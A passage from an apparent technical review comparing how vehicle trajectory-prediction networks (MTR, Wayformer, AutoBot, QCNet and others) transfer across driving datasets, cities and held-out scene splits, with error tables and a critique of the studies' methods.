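The matrix $\mathbf{R}$ rotates the displacement so that its first component lies along the agent's heading. A car that continues exactly as before has $\mathbf{d} = (1, 0)$. A car at 10 m/s that brakes and covers 20 m instead of 41 m has $\mathbf{d} = (0.49, 0)$. The values spread more widely with 1.1 seconds of history than with five, so the common format did make Waymo easier. A network trained on Waymo then has fewer hard examples to learn from, and Argoverse 2 is a harder test.

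The other explanation is noise. Yao estimated that the tracked positions of vehicles 20 m away are off by about 6 cm in Argoverse 2 and 3 cm in Waymo. Smooth curves may help more when a network is trained on noisy tracks and tested on clean ones than in the reverse case. The absolute errors don't fit this explanation well, because the all-agent polynomial model beat QCNet by 10% on the noisier Argoverse 2 tracks but did 3% worse than QCNet on the cleaner Waymo tracks.

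The dissertation adds a third possible explanation, that all the models used settings tuned for Argoverse 2. None of the three has been tested in a controlled experiment. The constant-velocity baseline would be a useful control, because any change in its error between datasets reflects only a difference in their difficulty. The 2025 paper measures departures from constant velocity but gives no score for the baseline.

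### Three datasets and three transformers

Feng and colleagues trained three transformers, MTR (60.1 million parameters), Wayformer (16.5 million) and AutoBot (1.5 million), on each of three datasets and tested each trained model on all three. The scores are brier-minFDE, which is the endpoint error in metres plus a penalty for giving the best path a low probability. "All" means the three training sets combined.

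| Tested on | Trained on | Training tracks | MTR | Wayformer | AutoBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 3.69 | 4.35 |
| nuScenes | Waymo | 1.8 million | 3.10 | 3.12 | 3.73 |
| nuScenes | All | 2.0 million | 2.27 | 2.32 | 3.07 |
| Argoverse 2 | Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 2.08 | 2.38 | 2.51 |
| Argoverse 2 | nuScenes | 32,000 | 4.50 | 4.68 | 4.48 |
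| Argoverse 2 | Waymo | 1.8 million | 3.63 | 3.60 | 3.23 |
| Argoverse 2 | All | 2.0 million | 1.99 | 2.12 | 2.54 |
| Waymo | Waymo | 1.8 million | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.47 |
| Waymo | nuScenes | 32,000 | 7.38 | 7.16 | 6.89 |
| Waymo | Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 4.68 | 4.80 | 4.43 |
| Waymo | All | 2.0 million | 2.13 | 2.09 | 2.47 |

Training on a different dataset from the one used for testing always raised the error, by 2% to about 250%. For all three models, Waymo was the best other dataset to train on and nuScenes the worst. The Waymo-trained Wayformer did almost as well on nuScenes as the one trained on nuScenes, with an error of 3.12 against 3.06. Training on Argoverse 2 and testing on Waymo raised the error by 79% to 129%, while the reverse raised it by 29% to 75%. Most of Yao's designs in the comparison above also degraded less when transferred from Waymo.

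Part of Waymo's advantage is its variety. When Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 30,000 random examples from each dataset, the model trained on Waymo still transferred best. They rate the difficulty of each example by the endpoint error of a linear Kalman filter, which extends the past motion much as the constant-velocity baseline does. About 24% of Waymo's tracks fall in the easiest group, with an error under 10 m, compared with about 42% in nuScenes and 46% in Argoverse 2. These shares are the study's closest equivalent to a constant-velocity score on each dataset, and they confirm that Waymo is the hardest of the three with two seconds of history. Waymo's share of turns is also about twice as large.

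More training data also helps. When AutoBot was trained on 1.8 million Waymo tracks instead of 30,000, its error fell by 23% on Waymo, 20% on Argoverse 2 and 16% on nuScenes. Its relative degradation on the other two datasets did not shrink, because the error fell slightly more on Waymo.

Training on all three datasets together improved the nuScenes results most, since nuScenes is the smallest. With no change to its design, AutoBot's average error on the nuScenes leaderboard fell from 1.37 m to 1.26 m, and its rank rose from 19th to 11th. MTR took first place with 0.96 m. According to Feng and colleagues, the pooled MTR is better for every type of path, but its score for stationary vehicles got worse, from 2.15 to 2.23. On right turns it improved from 4.82 to 3.53. Even with two million tracks, its score barely improved, from 4.25 to 4.20, in the scenes where the past is least informative,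 those in which the Kalman filter was 50 to 100 m off.

Datasets differ in annotation as well as in streets, so Feng and colleagues also moved AutoBot between cities within nuPlan, a single dataset built for planning research. They trained it on 10,000 examples from each city:

| Trained on | Tested on Pittsburgh | Tested on Boston | Tested on Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
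| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

Singapore drives on the left, which probably explains much of the drop in performance between it and the American cities. Driving side can't explain why a network trained on Boston data did so badly in Pittsburgh when one trained on Pittsburgh data did fairly well in Boston. Transfer depends on which city supplies the training data, so a test in only one direction can mislead about how different two cities are.

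### Held-out scenes within one dataset

Navarro and colleagues avoid differences in format by re-dividing one dataset. They took about 45,000 Waymo scenarios, a small part of the full data, and made three splits, each with an unusual group of scenes held out for testing. For each split, they used one rule to measure some property of every scenario and a second to set aside the extreme cases, usually the top 15%.

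The split on irrelevant agents uses the number of agents that people judged irrelevant in the CausalAgents study. The most crowded scenes form the test set, with their irrelevant agents deleted. The safety split uses a risk score calculated from the recording car's point of view and adapted from SafeShift, an earlier benchmark for finding subtly risky scenes. LongComp, a benchmark by some of the same researchers, instead tests models on combinations of driving situation and surrounding traffic held out from training.

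To split the data by road layout, the benchmark represents each map as a graph, summarises the graph's structure as a list of numbers, and groups similar maps into ten clusters. The most distinct clusters become the test set, and these turned out to be long, straight corridors with few crossings. The benchmark therefore tests whether networks trained on complicated city junctions can handle simple roads, but not the reverse.

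Navarro and colleagues score the models relative to a small learned model with 624,000 parameters, which receives only the recording car's own past track, without map or neighbours. They considered the constant-velocity baseline but rejected it because its poor performance would make differences between the other models less informative, so they report no constant-velocity scores under these shifts. They describe the small model as a two-layer encoder-decoder but don't specify its main operation, so it can't represent recurrent models in this comparison.

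For each error measure $m$, they divide the reference's error by the predictor's, on familiar and on held-out scenes, and take the geometric mean. The final score averages this over a set $\mathcal M$ of five measures:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal M|} \sum_{m \in \mathcal M} \sqrt{\frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{familiar}}}{m_{\text{familiar}}} \cdot \frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{held-out}}}{m_{\text{held-out}}}}$$

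The result is called quality when the small model is the reference, and stability when the reference is the predictor's own scores on a random split. On road layouts, the small model's endpoint error is 2.96 times Wayformer's on familiar scenes and 2.62 times on held-out ones, which gives a quality of 2.78 for endpoint error.

The table shows minFDE in metres on familiar and then held-out scenes. The last two columns average the scores for the three splits.

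| Model | Parameters (millions) | Irrelevant agents | Safety-critical scenes | Road layouts | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.6 | 11.36 → 12.76 (+12%) | 10.96 → 11.29 (+3%) | 8.04 → 7.68 (−5%) | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| AutoBot | 1.5 | 2.63 → 3.34 (+27%) | 2.76 → 3.35 (+21%) | 2.53 → 3.46 (+37%) | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| Scene Transformer | 7.6 | 4.43 → 5.45 (+23%) | 3.83 → 4.14 (+8%) | 3.88 → 4.56 (+17%) | 1.76 | 0.97 |
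| Wayformer | 15.1 | 2.43 → 2.94 (+21%) | 2.11 → 2.36 (+11%) | 2.72 → 2.93 (+8%) | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| MTR (reduced) | 27.2 | 3.24 → 3.93 (+21%) | 3.19 → 3.52 (+11%) | 3.24 → 3.49 (+8%) | 2.24 | 0.99 |

minFDE rose by an average of 21% for irrelevant agents, 11% for safety-critical scenes and 13% for road layouts. These means include the small model. For the four transformers alone, they are 23%, 13% and 17%. On a random split, the error changed by less than 1% on average.

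The small model was the most stable, but its endpoint error on the held-out scenes was 1.7 to 4.8 times that of the transformers, so it is more useful for gauging how difficult the scenes are than for predicting trajectories. It doesn't receive other agents as input, so deleting them can't affect it. Its 12% rise in error on the first split therefore suggests that the crowded scenes are harder to predict, which would account for about half of the transformers' rise. On the road-layout split, its error fell by 5%, so the held-out roads are probably easier, and the transformers' rises of 8% to 37% understate how poorly they transferred.

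Stability can hide a loss of accuracy because it averages five measures. MTR scored 0.99 on the split with irrelevant agents, close to the value for no change, although its endpoint error rose by 21%. One of the five measures is the collision rate, which counts predicted paths that come within 25 cm of another agent's recorded path. Removing most of the other agents cut this rate by 39% for MTR, which offset the higher endpoint error in the average. Displacement errors rose less on safety-critical scenes than on the other splits, but the transformers' collision rates rose by 21% to 45% there.

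AutoBot's low stability is doubtful evidence against small transformers. On the random split, its average error (minADE, 2.48 m) was nearly equal to its endpoint error (minFDE, 2.52 m), and in the familiar part of the safety split the average error was higher. An error that grows steadily averages about half its final value, and Wayformer's averaged 38%. Rahimi and Alahi trained an AutoBot whose average error on Argoverse 2 was only 6% above Wayformer's, so the design can do much better. Something probably went wrong in training or scoring this copy.

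Navarro and colleagues attribute all differences to the shift, but they trained each model once per split, which is too few runs to support that claim. The gaps between Wayformer and MTR are below one percentage point on every split, too small to interpret.

### Size against built-in assumptions

A small network with strong assumptions might transfer better because it can't memorise the peculiarities of its training set. The polynomial model seems to support this, but the size control in the 2024 study complicates it. Yao and colleagues shrank QCNet to 413,000 parameters and Forecast-MAE to 313,000, about the size of their polynomial model. On Waymo, the small QCNet did worse than the polynomial model on both minADE and minFDE with six paths. The full-size QCNet had beaten the polynomial model there, so its extra parameters had helped in unfamiliar scenes too. But the polynomial model reached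 similar accuracy to the full-size QCNet with 4% of the parameters, so its restricted input and output seem to help, at least at this size.

The results of Feng and colleagues for three transformers are less consistent. AutoBot, the smallest, was the least accurate of the three whenever they were tested on the dataset they were trained on. Yet it had the lowest error in four of the six transfers between datasets, including both directions between Argoverse 2 and Waymo, and the highest in the other two, both to nuScenes. Size can't be the only reason, because AutoBot also differs from MTR and Wayformer in design.

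Larger networks gain more from extra data. Pooling the three training sets cut nuScenes error by 21% for MTR and 24% for Wayformer, but only 9% for AutoBot. On Argoverse 2, MTR improved by 4% and Wayformer by 11%, while AutoBot got 1% worse. Feng and colleagues attribute this to capacity, meaning how much a network can learn. Capacity is probably part of the explanation, but Wayformer gained more than MTR, which is nearly four times as large.

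In Yao's experiments, the small all-agent polynomial model came closer to QCNet on the larger dataset, although more data should also favour model capacity over built-in assumptions. Its minADE was 23% higher than QCNet's on Argoverse 2 but only 3% higher on Waymo, which has more than twice the training data. Waymo's cleaner tracks, its easier scenes, or the use of settings tuned for Argoverse 2 could each have narrowed the gap, so the result isn't evidence that small models use extra data better.

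None of the networks in these experiments is mainly recurrent or convolutional, so the closest evidence comes from two earlier results. More training data made the LSTM-based MultiPath++ less sensitive to irrelevant agents, so attention-based models are not the only ones that benefit from more data. The two baselines of the Shifts dataset, which process images with a convolutional network and produce paths with a recurrent one, had errors 31% and 26% higher in unfamiliar cities than in Moscow. Those increases are close to QCNet's 29% from Argoverse 2 to Waymo, but the comparison means little because nobody knows whether Moscow differs as much from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor as Argoverse 2 does from Waymo. Feng and colleagues published their software with a standard format for adding models, so someone could test MultiPath++ or LaneGCN on the same transfers as the three transformers.
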